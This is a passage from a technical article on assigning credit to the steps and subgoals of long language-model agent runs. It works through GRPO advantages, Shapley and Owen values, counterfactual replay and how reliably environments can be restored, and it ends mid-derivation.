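# Axioms for assigning credit across the nested steps of long agent trajectories

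## Agent trajectories, nested steps and the Shapley value

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to the result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error from a numerical reward. AI agents have made it harder. These are language models that work on a task over many rounds, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the output. An agent may take a hundred actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and the reward at the end is usually a single number. Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group produces jointly, has rules for splitting such a number, including rules for groups within larger groups. An agent's actions are nested in much the same way, so these rules and the axioms behind them are candidates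 for scoring the parts of a run.

### The anatomy of a trajectory

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The model writes a few sentences about where the fault might be, searches the code base, opens one of the files it finds, edits it and stops. A test suite then runs. The trajectory is the full record of the model's text, its tool calls and the environment's responses.

The top layer of the record consists of subgoals, here finding the faulty code and repairing it. Each subgoal takes one or more turns, and a turn is one complete response from the model plus the environment's reply. A turn may include a tool call with some sentences around it, and all of the model's output consists of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A step is whichever of these units receives credit at the level under discussion. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang,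 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, uses nearly the same layers, dividing a run into turns, turns into segments and segments into tokens. It has no layer for subgoals. An agent's output does not always identify its subgoals, so a person or a program has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

Agent runs are much longer than single-turn answers. A model answers a grade-school problem from the GSM8K maths benchmark in one turn of 200 to 800 tokens. Agent tasks, on Zhang's figures, typically take from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely use 100,000 tokens or more. Tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, take 20 to over 100 turns and use 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens. One reported set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens per turn.

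### Outcome reward, advantage and process reward

Whether the tests pass determines the outcome reward, a single score for the finished trajectory. To learn from this reward, a training algorithm needs an advantage, which measures how much better an action or a whole trajectory did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the corresponding tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, with the size of the advantage determining how strongly. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate a baseline at every token. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself, so training it takes a lot of compute and memory.

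*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), did away with the critic. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task, scores each one, and compares the scores within the group. For token $t$ of attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of the two successful attempts gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token of the six failures gets about −0.58. The advantage does not depend on the token's position $t$, which is absent from the right side of the formula. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves the same for a version that skips dividing by the standard deviation. If $k$ of $R$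 attempts succeed, all tokens of a success get $1 - k/R$ and all tokens of a failure get $-k/R$. When all attempts succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Giving every smaller unit the same advantage in this way is called broadcasting. *ReMaRL* (November 2026), a paper on diffusion language models, still uses it, giving all actions in a trajectory one normalized advantage. The rule is very coarse for a long agent run. As Zhang notes, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

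The main problem with broadcasting is noise. Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO from REINFORCE, the simplest method in its family, and show that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state does not bias the estimate. Over enough runs, a search that makes no difference appears in both successes and failures, so the updates that make it more or less likely roughly cancel. How many runs are enough is an open question. Zhang at one point puts the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly a hundred times worse in a 100-turn run than in a single-turn one. Zhang makes a safer statement later in the same survey, that no such multiplier follows from length alone, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the actions' gradients vary together.

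A process reward model scores individual steps instead. *DeepSeekMath* already included a variant of GRPO that used one. The algorithm normalizes the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end. Suppose three steps have normalized scores of 0.5, −1 and 1.5. Tokens in the first step then get an advantage of 1.0, tokens in the second get 0.5 and tokens in the third get 1.5. The second step has the lowest score but still gets a positive advantage, because the step after it scored well. The credit a step receives therefore depends on what the scores mean and how the training algorithm combines them, as well as on the scores themselves.

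Step credit has uses besides training. In selection, the scores help to choose among several attempts by the same model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), for example, used process reward models in majority voting on maths problems. In diagnosis, the scores help to find where a failed run went wrong, but a low score can mislead. Zhang separates decision errors, where the agent had the information and chose badly, from information gaps, where no available action could have provided the information it needed, and from sensible exploration that found nothing. Most current methods score all three by the outcome.

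### The Shapley value of three tool calls

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of $N$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines the worth of a group as what it can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. For a trajectory, the players are steps, and $v(S)$ is the worth of the steps in $S$ without the others. Measuring this is a separate problem, because the agent ran only the whole sequence. The marginal contribution of step $i$ to $S$ is the change in worth when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

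The bug fix can be cut down to three tool calls. The subgoal "locate" contains a search and a read, the subgoal "repair" contains an edit, and success is worth 1. What the calls contribute depends on the bug, and three cases cover most of what can happen:

- All needed: the search finds the file, the read shows the faulty line, and the edit fixes it. Only the full set of three has worth 1.
- Either suffices: the search results happen to display the faulty line, so the edit works after a search or after a read. Any set with the edit and at least one of the other two has worth 1.
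- Idle search: the bug report already named the file. A set has worth 1 if it contains the read and the edit, with or without the search.

Crediting each step with the worth lost when it alone is deleted is an obvious method, but it can give out too much credit or give none to steps that helped. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows the first problem with what amounts to the "all needed" case. Deleting any one of the three steps loses the whole worth of 1, so the credits total 3 when there is only 1 to share. In "either suffices", the method gives 0 to the search, 0 to the read and 1 to the edit. These credits total 1, but the search and the read get nothing for locating the bug, although an agent that skipped both would have failed.

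Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was to let the players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and to give each player its average marginal contribution to those already there. The Shapley value of step $i$ is

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the steps in $S$ come before $i$, because the steps before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the steps after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The formula averages over all $n!$ orders, including those in which the edit comes before the search, which no real agent run would follow.

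Three steps can be ordered in six ways. In each order, exactly one step raises the worth from 0 to 1, and that step receives full credit for that order.

| Joining order | All needed | Either suffices | Idle search |
|---|---|---|---|
| search, read, edit | edit | edit | edit |
| search, edit, read | read | edit | read |
| read, search, edit | edit | edit | edit |
| read, edit, search | search | edit | edit |
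| edit, search, read | read | search | read |
| edit, read, search | search | read | read |
| Credit for (search, read, edit) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

The middle column has a precedent in economics. Shapley analyzes a market where one trader owns a left glove, two others each own a right glove, and only a pair can be sold, for one dollar. The left glove's owner gets 0.667 and the other two get 0.167 each, the same values as for the edit and its two interchangeable helpers. The Shapley value gives the right gloves' owners something because either could complete the pair if the other were absent, whereas competitive pricing would give them nothing because there are more right gloves than left.

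Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, gets the same numbers without using joining orders. He rewrites a game as a list of fixed benefits and charges, each of which applies when at least one of its users is present, and splits each item equally among its users. "Either suffices" becomes a benefit of 1 for the edit, a benefit of 1 shared by the search and the read, and a charge of 1 shared by all three. The edit gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the search and the read get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

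Three steps have only eight subsets, so the calculation is quick. Each further step doubles the number, and a run of 64 turns has about 18 billion billion subsets. Exact Shapley credits for a real agent run are therefore impractical to compute, even at the level of turns, unless the worth function has some special structure that shortens the calculation. Otherwise, one has to estimate them from a sample.

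### The four axioms

A uniqueness theorem is a stronger argument for the Shapley value than the story about joining orders. *Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) lists the standard axioms, which are as follows when applied to steps.

- Conservation: the credits add up to $v(N)$, the worth of the whole trajectory. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Null step: a step that changes the worth of no set of other steps gets zero credit. The search in "idle search" is one.
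- Symmetry: two steps with the same marginal contributions get the same credit, as the search and the read do in "either suffices".
- Additivity: if $v$ and $w$ are two worth functions on the same steps, the credits for $v + w$ are the credits for $v$ plus the credits for $w$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley himself listed three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his efficiency axiom also covered null players.

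People tend to forget the additivity axiom. Zhang, for example, incorrectly calls the Shapley value the only method that satisfies the other three. The rule that divides $v(N)$ equally among all steps that are not null also conserves the total, gives null steps nothing and treats like steps alike, yet it gives each step 1/3 in "either suffices". Additivity excludes this rule. Suppose that one test passes if the agent searched and edited, a second passes if it read and edited, and the score is the number of tests passed. Applying the equal split to each test gives (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), which sum to (1/2, 1/2, 1). Applying it to the combined score of 2 gives every step 2/3. The edit's credit would then depend on whether the tests were scored separately or together.

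The case for additivity is less obvious when a run has only one verdict, but two results make it easier to accept. The first, a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young that Hart reports, replaces additivity and the null-step axiom with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with conservation and symmetry, this requirement again yields only the Shapley value. The second result addresses the concern that additivity compares several games while a trajectory supplies only one. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine a game's value even when they are applied only to its subgames (the same game with some players left out) and to the games obtained by adding and subtracting those subgames.

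Symmetry is the axiom that causes trouble for nested steps. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, point out that averaging over all orders implicitly treats the contributors as interchangeable. They are discussing training data copied from other data, but the point also applies to an agent's tool calls. The formula ignores that the search and the read belong to one subgoal and the edit to another. In "all needed" it gives each call 1/3, so "locate" gets 2/3 and "repair" gets 1/3, only because "locate" is logged as two steps. If the agent had used a tool that searches and opens the file in a single call, the work and the outcome would be the same, but there would be two necessary steps with 1/2 each.

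## What an incomplete trajectory is worth

The calculations for the bug fix began with a list of which sets of tool calls succeed. A real run gives only the worth of the full set, so someone has to define and measure the worths of the other sets. Dubey revives a forgotten axiom from Shapley's 1951 working paper, which says that the value depends only on the characteristic function $v$. He points out that this is a real assumption, because two situations with the same worths get the same division, however those worths came about. If the agent could not have edited a file without first seeing it, that affects the credits only if $v$ reflects it.

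### Five definitions

The simplest definition deletes the steps outside $S$ and scores what remains. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for single answers from a language model. It fills the gaps with blank spaces and uses a trained reward model $r$ to score the prompt $x$ together with the partial answer $y_S$, so $v(S) = r(x, y_S)$. The scorer must therefore be able to evaluate text with gaps. Cao and colleagues concede that a scorer built to check only final answers may not be able to do this, and a test suite is such a scorer. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the problem for search queries by scoring only stretches of consecutive segments.

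For an agent, deletion could mean cutting steps from the transcript and rescoring the text, or cutting them from the list of actions and replaying the others in a fresh copy of the repository. In "either suffices", literal replay gives the edit all the credit. The recorded edit already contains the corrected line, so it works on a fresh copy without the search or the read, and every set containing it has worth 1. The worths in the original example are for an agent that has to write the edit again from what it has seen. Some sets have no sensible worth under either reading. If the editing tool rejects changes to a file that the agent never opened, an edit without a read produces only an error message, and that set's score reflects a rule of the tool.

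Replacing the missing steps avoids gaps. The steps in $S$ stay as they were, a reference action takes the place of each of the others, and the environment runs the result:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{steps in } S \text{ kept, references elsewhere}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{references throughout}]$$

Here $R$ is the outcome reward, and the subtraction makes the empty set worth 0. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use a one-step relative of this definition to train a coding agent. Their method restores the repository to its state before a chosen action, samples a different action from the model, lets the model finish the task, and subtracts the new outcome from the original one. On average this gives

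$$Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q}[Q(s,a')]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected outcome after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and $q$ is the distribution of alternatives.

A step's value depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. Suppose the agent opens the right file 90% of the time, and succeeds with probability 0.8 when it does and 0.3 when it opens a wrong one. Opening the right file is then worth 0.5 compared with opening a wrong one, but only 0.05 compared with the agent's average success rate of 0.75. Li and colleagues exclude the original action from the alternatives, so their method estimates the larger number.

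Replacement also assumes that the kept steps still fit. An edit to line 40 of one file may be pointless if the reference search before it turned up a different file. Deletion has a version of the same problem, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyze in *The Trace Is the State* for teams of agents that pass messages to each other. Deleting a message leaves later agents with inputs that they would rarely or never see in a normal run. When they receive messages word for word, the distribution of their inputs shifts by at least the probability that the sender would have written something other than the empty message. Extra runs do not reduce the resulting error. The error is the same for all alternatives at one decision point, so it does not change their ranking, but it varies between decision points and distorts comparisons between steps.

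A third approach stops the run after step $t$ and lets a policy $\pi$ finish it. The continuation value is the expected outcome, which Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, write as

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t]$$

Subtracting the value at the start gives $v(\{1,\dots,t\}) = V^\pi(s_t) - V^\pi(s_0)$. The agent reached each of these states, so each value is meaningful. But the definition covers only prefixes, the sets made of the first $t$ steps, so the value of the search and the edit without the read is undefined.

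Dubey extends the Shapley value to games in which some sets cannot form, but the extension fails here because it requires an invertible matrix. The matrix has a 1 wherever two feasible sets share a member and a 0 elsewhere. All non-empty prefixes share the first step, so every entry is 1 and the matrix cannot be inverted. One must either define the missing worths another way or use a rule that needs only prefixes. Prefix differences are one such rule, and *SPRM* (2026) proves that a Shapley-style average reduces to them when the recorded order is the only one allowed.

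A learned predictor, or critic, estimates continuation values without running anything. Manvi and colleagues note that such a model has to infer both what counts as success and how the policy would continue, with little to learn from except final rewards. They therefore also give it other attempts at the same task, along with their rewards. These must exclude the attempt being evaluated, because a predictor given that attempt's outcome will return it, which makes every advantage zero and leaves nothing to learn from.

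Predictors can be far off. In a two-agent workflow, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages by continuing the run from each one, using 16 continuations per message as a reference. Rankings based on four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

The last option is a judge, usually a language model that reads the transcript and rates each step or names the one at fault. To get a worth function, one would have to ask the judge how the run would have gone with only the steps in $S$. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Their example is AgentLocate, which defines the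 decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would reverse the outcome, but has a judge reason about the correction without trying it. A judge will also return a number for an impossible set of steps, whereas running those steps in the environment would produce an error.

### One run, several sets of credits

Suppose the agent in "either suffices" searched, read and edited, in that order. The table gives the value at each point of the run, and each step's credit is the change in value it brings. The last row uses invented success rates for an agent that can often solve the task unaided.

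| Definition | Start | After search | After read | After edit | Credit for (search, read, edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Continuation by a policy that always edits correctly but never looks anything up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Continuation by an agent that often succeeds | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | (0.3, 0, 0.1) |

With deletion, the search and the read are worth nothing until the edit uses them. The policy in the second row fails if it starts from the beginning, because it has not seen the faulty line. Once the search has displayed that line, the policy is certain to succeed, so the edit adds nothing. All the credit therefore moves from the last step to the first, even though the run, its outcome and the rule for dividing credit are the same in both rows.

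The credits in the third row total 0.4. The remaining 0.6 was already expected before the agent acted, so conservation holds only for the improvement over that starting value.

### When an experiment identifies credit, and when logs cannot

Zhang sets out what a comparison between two actions measures. Let $a$ be the action taken, $a'$ a reference action drawn from a declared distribution $q$, and $z$ the complete state just before the step. Let $\rho$ be the protocol for everything afterwards, including which policy continues, how long it may run, what scores the result and how the random numbers arise. The credit is

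$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z \text{ matched},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\bigr]$$

where $\tau^{a}$ is the trajectory with action $a$ at that step. Zhang's first result is that if an experimenter restores the same $z$ before both actions and applies $\rho$ to both branches, the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Both actions have to be possible in that state. The result guarantees nothing about credit in general, because a new reference action or a new continuing policy defines a new quantity.

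The second result concerns people who have only the logs. Zhang constructs a hidden variable $Z$, a fair coin flip that determines the action, with a text history that never varies and a reward that is always 1. For a concrete version, let runs land on server 1 or server 2 with equal probability. The software around the agent makes it search first on server 1 and read first on server 2, and the log omits the server. All runs succeed. Two different worlds fit these logs equally well:

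| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, search first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World A, read first | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| World B, search first | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| World B, read first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Searching first beats reading first by 1/2 in world A and loses by 1/2 in world B. The worlds differ only in what would happen after reading first on server 1 or searching first on server 2, and no run did either. More logs collected the same way would not reveal even the sign of the credit. Adding the server's name to the logs would not be enough either, because someone would still have to restore server 1 and read first there.

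Zhang allows credit to be assigned from logs if two conditions hold. Among runs in the same state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out, and both actions must sometimes be taken. The example breaks the first condition if the state leaves out the server, and the second if the state includes it.

### Re-feeding, resuming and restoring

Experimenters can use three operations to rerun a trajectory, and Zhang warns against treating them as equivalent. Re-feeding gives the model the text so far as a new prompt. Resuming the decoder continues from the model's stored internal state, including the intermediate results it cached while writing. Restoring the environment returns files, programs and databases to an earlier point, so it can bring back a deleted file, which the other two operations cannot do.

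Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the difference between re-feeding and resuming. The two differ slightly because rounding depends on how the hardware groups requests and on whether it processes text all at once or token by token. Matteson swapped single tokens in maths solutions at points where the model was nearly undecided, then compared outcomes. In the main experiment, re-feeding changed the sign of the credit in 33.8% of cases, counting zero as its own sign, while repeating the resumed run changed it in 15.1%.

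Most of these changes were moves to or from zero, and they showed no consistent direction, so averages over many tokens should be fairly safe, but picking out individual "critical" tokens is much riskier. When Matteson turned on software that removes the rounding differences, all disagreements vanished, which is good evidence that rounding caused them. The experiment covered only close decisions in grade-school maths, and the error rates may well differ for whole tool calls.

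Restoring an environment is harder. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during agent training, divides the environment's state into files, running programs and external systems. Replaying recorded actions from an uncertain state is unsafe because repeating many actions, such as appending a line to a file, changes the state again. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes snapshots that save running programs as well as files, but network connections close on restoration, and the accompanying checks do not prove that the restored state is complete. Li and colleagues give a precise standard for restoration, calling a sandbox forkable at horizon $h$ if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions produces the same distribution of trajectories from the restored copy as from the original.

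A snapshot can appear identical to the original and still fail that standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, and ran a fixed script from each. The snapshots had the same digital fingerprints as the originals, and five copies of each state always behaved alike. But the copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the stream of random numbers, and saving it removed every divergence. The final scores had matched throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the fault.

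The transcript and the environment also have to match. If an experimenter deletes a bad edit from the transcript but leaves it in the repository, the agent continues from a combination that no real run could produce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE benchmark, which shows how much the state of the repository matters. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each time from a correct repository, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work.

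The protocol also covers randomness after the step. If the original branch succeeds and the alternative fails, the reason may be a lucky later query. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, give both branches the same random numbers from the next turn on. This works for their search agents because the search tool and the grader are deterministic. The expected credit is the same as with fresh random numbers, in agreement with Zhang, but credits with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%. For a single run, shared randomness helps show whether that run would have succeeded with another query, while fresh randomness helps show how runs from that point turn out in general.

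### Removing a whole subgoal

Removing "locate" from the bug fix means removing the search, the read, the sentences around them and any changes they made to the environment. Under the worths in "either suffices", the remaining edit is worth 0. A more generous definition would let the agent replan. Without a search tool, it might run the tests and find the faulty line in the error message. This definition gives a replacement worth, with whatever the agent does without the subgoal as the reference.

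Either definition can work, as long as both levels use the same one. The worth of "locate" as a single player has to equal the worth of the set containing the search and the read. If an engineer measures subgoals by replanning and tool calls by deletion, the two sets of credits come from different games, and no rule will reliably make the tool calls' credits add up to their subgoal's credit.

Nested rules require the worth of fewer sets of steps than the Shapley value does. Suppose a run has two subgoals, A and B, with three tool calls each. To divide A's credit among its own calls, a rule such as the Owen value uses only sets that combine some of A's calls with all of B's or none of them. It never uses a set with one call from A and two from B. This is because the rule adds each subgoal's calls consecutively, so B is either complete or absent whenever a call from A joins. Cao and colleagues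 use the same restriction for phrases within a text, mainly to save computation. In this run, it reduces the number of sets to evaluate from 64 to 28.

The restriction also removes many of the sets that make least sense for an agent, such as half a search combined with half a repair, but it still allows an edit without any "locate" steps. In the three-call example it removes no sets, because "repair" is a single call and cannot be half done.

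### The many-Shapley-values objection

The uniqueness theorem looks much less impressive if the choice of worth can move all the credit from the edit to the search. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, made this objection about a different use of the Shapley value, dividing a model's prediction among its input features. Many methods were justified by the same theorem but produced very different results because each handled absent features differently.

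In one example, a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. In nearly all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is about 2.5. One very rare point has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, so its output is 25. Suppose $v(S)$ is the average output over data points that match the rare point on the features in $S$. Matching either feature alone singles out the rare point and raises the average from 2.5 to 25, so each feature gets half of the 22.5 increase, although the model never uses $x$. The null-step axiom holds for $v$, in which $x$ is not null, but fails for the model, which is what people wanted to know about.

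The same thing can happen with trajectories when someone estimates worth by averaging over logged runs that contain the same steps. If only careful agents run the idle search, and careful agents usually fix the bug, the search will get credit for results that come from the agents' care.

Sundararajan and Najmi's remedy is to set absent features to the values of a chosen baseline input and to state the axioms for the model itself. With two more axioms and some technical conditions, this again singles out one method, which they call Baseline Shapley. It is a form of replacement worth, but the proof does not carry over directly to agents, because the extra axioms concern rescaling and increasing a numerical feature, and a tool call has no scale. Someone also still has to choose the baseline. For a loan decision, for instance, they suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's age, so that the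 explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

The objection defeats any argument that credits are right just because they are Shapley values. It is weaker against someone who declares a worth function before computing anything, because the axioms then leave no room to adjust the credits and other people can check the measurements. Zhang proposes the CA-ID Card as a form for such declarations. Its fields cover the unit and reference action, the state, how the intervention was made, the protocol followed afterwards, the uncertainty, and how the credit enters training. Each field comes with a control or a result that would count against the claim.

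Several such controls already exist. *ReplayRCA* (2026) runs a placebo, in which the agent's original action is restored and continued in the same way as the replacement, so that the process itself does not earn credit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often restored runs agree with live ones. The restored runs must be continued afresh because, as *SecondChance* (2026) notes, restoring a checkpoint and replaying a finished continuation are separate operations, and the replay can diverge on its own. An axiom can also supply a test. An experimenter could insert a harmless call that prints the current directory and check that it gets close to zero credit. If it does not, either the extra text affected the agent or the measurement of worth is faulty.

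These tests can show that a worth was measured badly, but not which of two well-measured worths to use. In the bug fix, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) are each correct under their declared definitions, and the choice between them depends on what the credit is for. A developer who wants to drop a tool from the workflow needs to know what happens without it, preferably with the agent free to adapt. Training requires a measure of how an action changed the prospects of the policy about to be updated.

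## The Owen value: dividing credit among subgoals, then among their steps

When the bug fix needs all three tool calls, the Shapley value gives "locate" twice as much credit as "repair", because it treats the search, the read and the edit as three unrelated players. *Values of Games with a Priori Unions* (Owen, 1977) modifies the Shapley value for games in which some players are more likely to act together than others, for example because of personal or political affinities. The steps in an agent's subgoal are related because they share a purpose. The search and the read, for example, both help find the faulty line.

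The Owen value takes the grouping as an input. Let $\mathcal{B} = \{B_1, \dots, B_m\}$ be a partition of the steps into unions, and let $M = \{1, \dots, m\}$ be the unions' labels. In the quotient game each union acts as a single player, and a set $Q$ of unions has the worth of all their steps together:

$$v^{\mathcal{B}}(Q) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{j \in Q} B_j\Bigr)$$

For the bug fix, the quotient game has two players, "locate" and "repair". Each is worth 0 alone, and together they are worth 1. These values are the same in "all needed", "either suffices" and "idle search", although the three cases differ inside "locate".

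### Three ways to calculate the same credits

Like the Shapley value, the Owen value is an average over joining orders, but it uses only the orders in which the steps of each union join consecutively. Casajus and Tido Takeng (2021), in *Second-Order Productivity, Second-Order Payoffs, and the Owen Value*, describe these as the orders that respect the partition. Four of the six orders for the bug fix qualify, and the other two put the edit between the search and the read. As before, the table shows which step raises the worth from 0 to 1.

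| Joining order | All needed | Either suffices | Idle search |
|---|---|---|---|
| search, read, edit | edit | edit | edit |
| read, search, edit | edit | edit | edit |
| edit, search, read | read | search | read |
| edit, read, search | search | read | read |
| Credit for (search, read, edit) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

"Repair" joins last in half of these orders, so the edit gets 1/2 in every case. With more steps, the restriction removes most orders. Six calls, split into two subgoals of three, can join in 720 orders, of which 72 keep each subgoal's calls together.

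A formula gives the same average without listing the orders. For a step $i$ in union $B_k$, Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, write it as

$$Ow_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \sum_{Q \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \; \sum_{S \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{q!\,(m-q-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{s!\,(b_k-s-1)!}{b_k!} \Bigl[ v\Bigl(\bigcup_{j \in Q} B_j \cup S \cup \{i\}\Bigr) - v\Bigl(\bigcup_{j \in Q} B_j \cup S\Bigr) \Bigr]$$

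where $q$, $s$ and $b_k$ are the sizes of $Q$, $S$ and $B_k$. Both fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, the first for the order in which the unions join and the second for the order of the steps inside $B_k$.

The search's credit is a sum of four terms, one for each combination of whether the edit has joined and whether the read has joined. Each term has weight 1/4 because both fractions are always 1/2. In "all needed", the search adds 1 only if both have joined. In "either suffices", it adds 1 only if the edit has joined and the read has not. Only one term is nonzero in each case, so the search gets credit of 1/4 in both.

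Grouping a run of 64 turns into eight subgoals of eight turns cuts the number of marginal contributions that determine each turn's credit from about 9 billion billion to $2^7 \times 2^7 = 16{,}384$. That is still far more than anyone would measure by rerunning an agent.

*The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes Owen's original idea as applying the Shapley value twice. The first application divides the total among the unions in the quotient game. The second divides each union's share among its members in an internal game. In the internal game, the worth of a subset $S$ of the union is the Shapley value $S$ would get in the quotient game if it replaced the union and the union's other members were absent. For "locate", the internal worths are as follows.

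| Subset of "locate" | All needed | Either suffices | Idle search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Read only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Search and read | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In "all needed", the call that joins second adds the 1/2, and in "either suffices", the call that joins first does. Each call is in that position in half of the orders, so in both cases it gets 1/4. In "idle search", the read adds the 1/2 in either order, so it gets all of it and the search gets 0.

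The internal game measures what one or more of a subgoal's steps could obtain by working with the other subgoals. The search and the read, separately or together, fix nothing without an edit, so a division based on what they achieve alone would give them no credit to divide.

### Level agreement

A person who looks at the credits for subgoals and then at the credits for tool calls will expect the second set to add up to the first. This is level agreement, and it follows from the joining orders. Suppose that the steps in a set $A$, made of whole unions, have already joined, and that the steps $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_b$ of union $B_k$ come next. Their marginal contributions add up to

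$$[v(A \cup \{i_1\}) - v(A)] + [v(A \cup \{i_1, i_2\}) - v(A \cup \{i_1\})] + \dots + [v(A \cup B_k) - v(A \cup B_k \setminus \{i_b\})]$$

Every intermediate worth appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves $v(A \cup B_k) - v(A)$. That is the marginal contribution of the whole union in the quotient game. Each ordering of the unions occurs equally often among the permitted joining orders, so averaging gives

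$$\sum_{i \in B_k} Ow_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \varphi_k(v^{\mathcal{B}})$$

where $\varphi_k$ is the union's Shapley value in the quotient game. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, credit this observation to a 1992 paper by Eyal Winter.

The plain Shapley value lacks the property, so combining the search and the read into one call lowered the credit of "locate" from 2/3 to 1/2. The cancellation fails because an edit can join between the search and the read.

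Level agreement lets a developer work from the top down, crediting the subgoals first and then dividing one subgoal's credit among its calls without having to divide the others. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga state a related axiom, coordination, under which changes inside other subgoals don't affect the credit of a subgoal's steps. Suppose the developer first believes that the bug fix needed all three calls, then finds that the search results had displayed the faulty line, so "either suffices" is the right description. The worth of the edit is unchanged, both with all of "locate" and with none of it. The Owen value therefore leaves the edit's credit at 1/2, whereas the Shapley value raises it from 1/3 to 2/3.

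### Five axioms and the proof by unanimity games

Owen singled out his value with five axioms. Conservation, additivity and the null-step property are the same as for the Shapley value, with the partition held fixed. Two new axioms take the place of symmetry:

- Symmetry within unions: two steps in the same union with the same marginal contributions get the same credit.
- Symmetry across unions: two unions with the same marginal contributions in the quotient game get the same total credit.

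Ordinary symmetry no longer holds for steps in different unions. In "all needed", the search and the edit have identical marginal contributions, yet the search gets 1/4 and the edit 1/2. Casajus and Tido Takeng point out that symmetry within unions becomes ordinary symmetry when all steps form one union, and that symmetry across unions does so when every step is its own union. In both cases the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

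The proof that no other rule satisfies the five axioms breaks the game into very simple ones. For any non-empty set $T$ of steps, let $u_T$ be the game in which $T$ must be complete, so that $u_T(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call it a unanimity game. Every worth function is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way:

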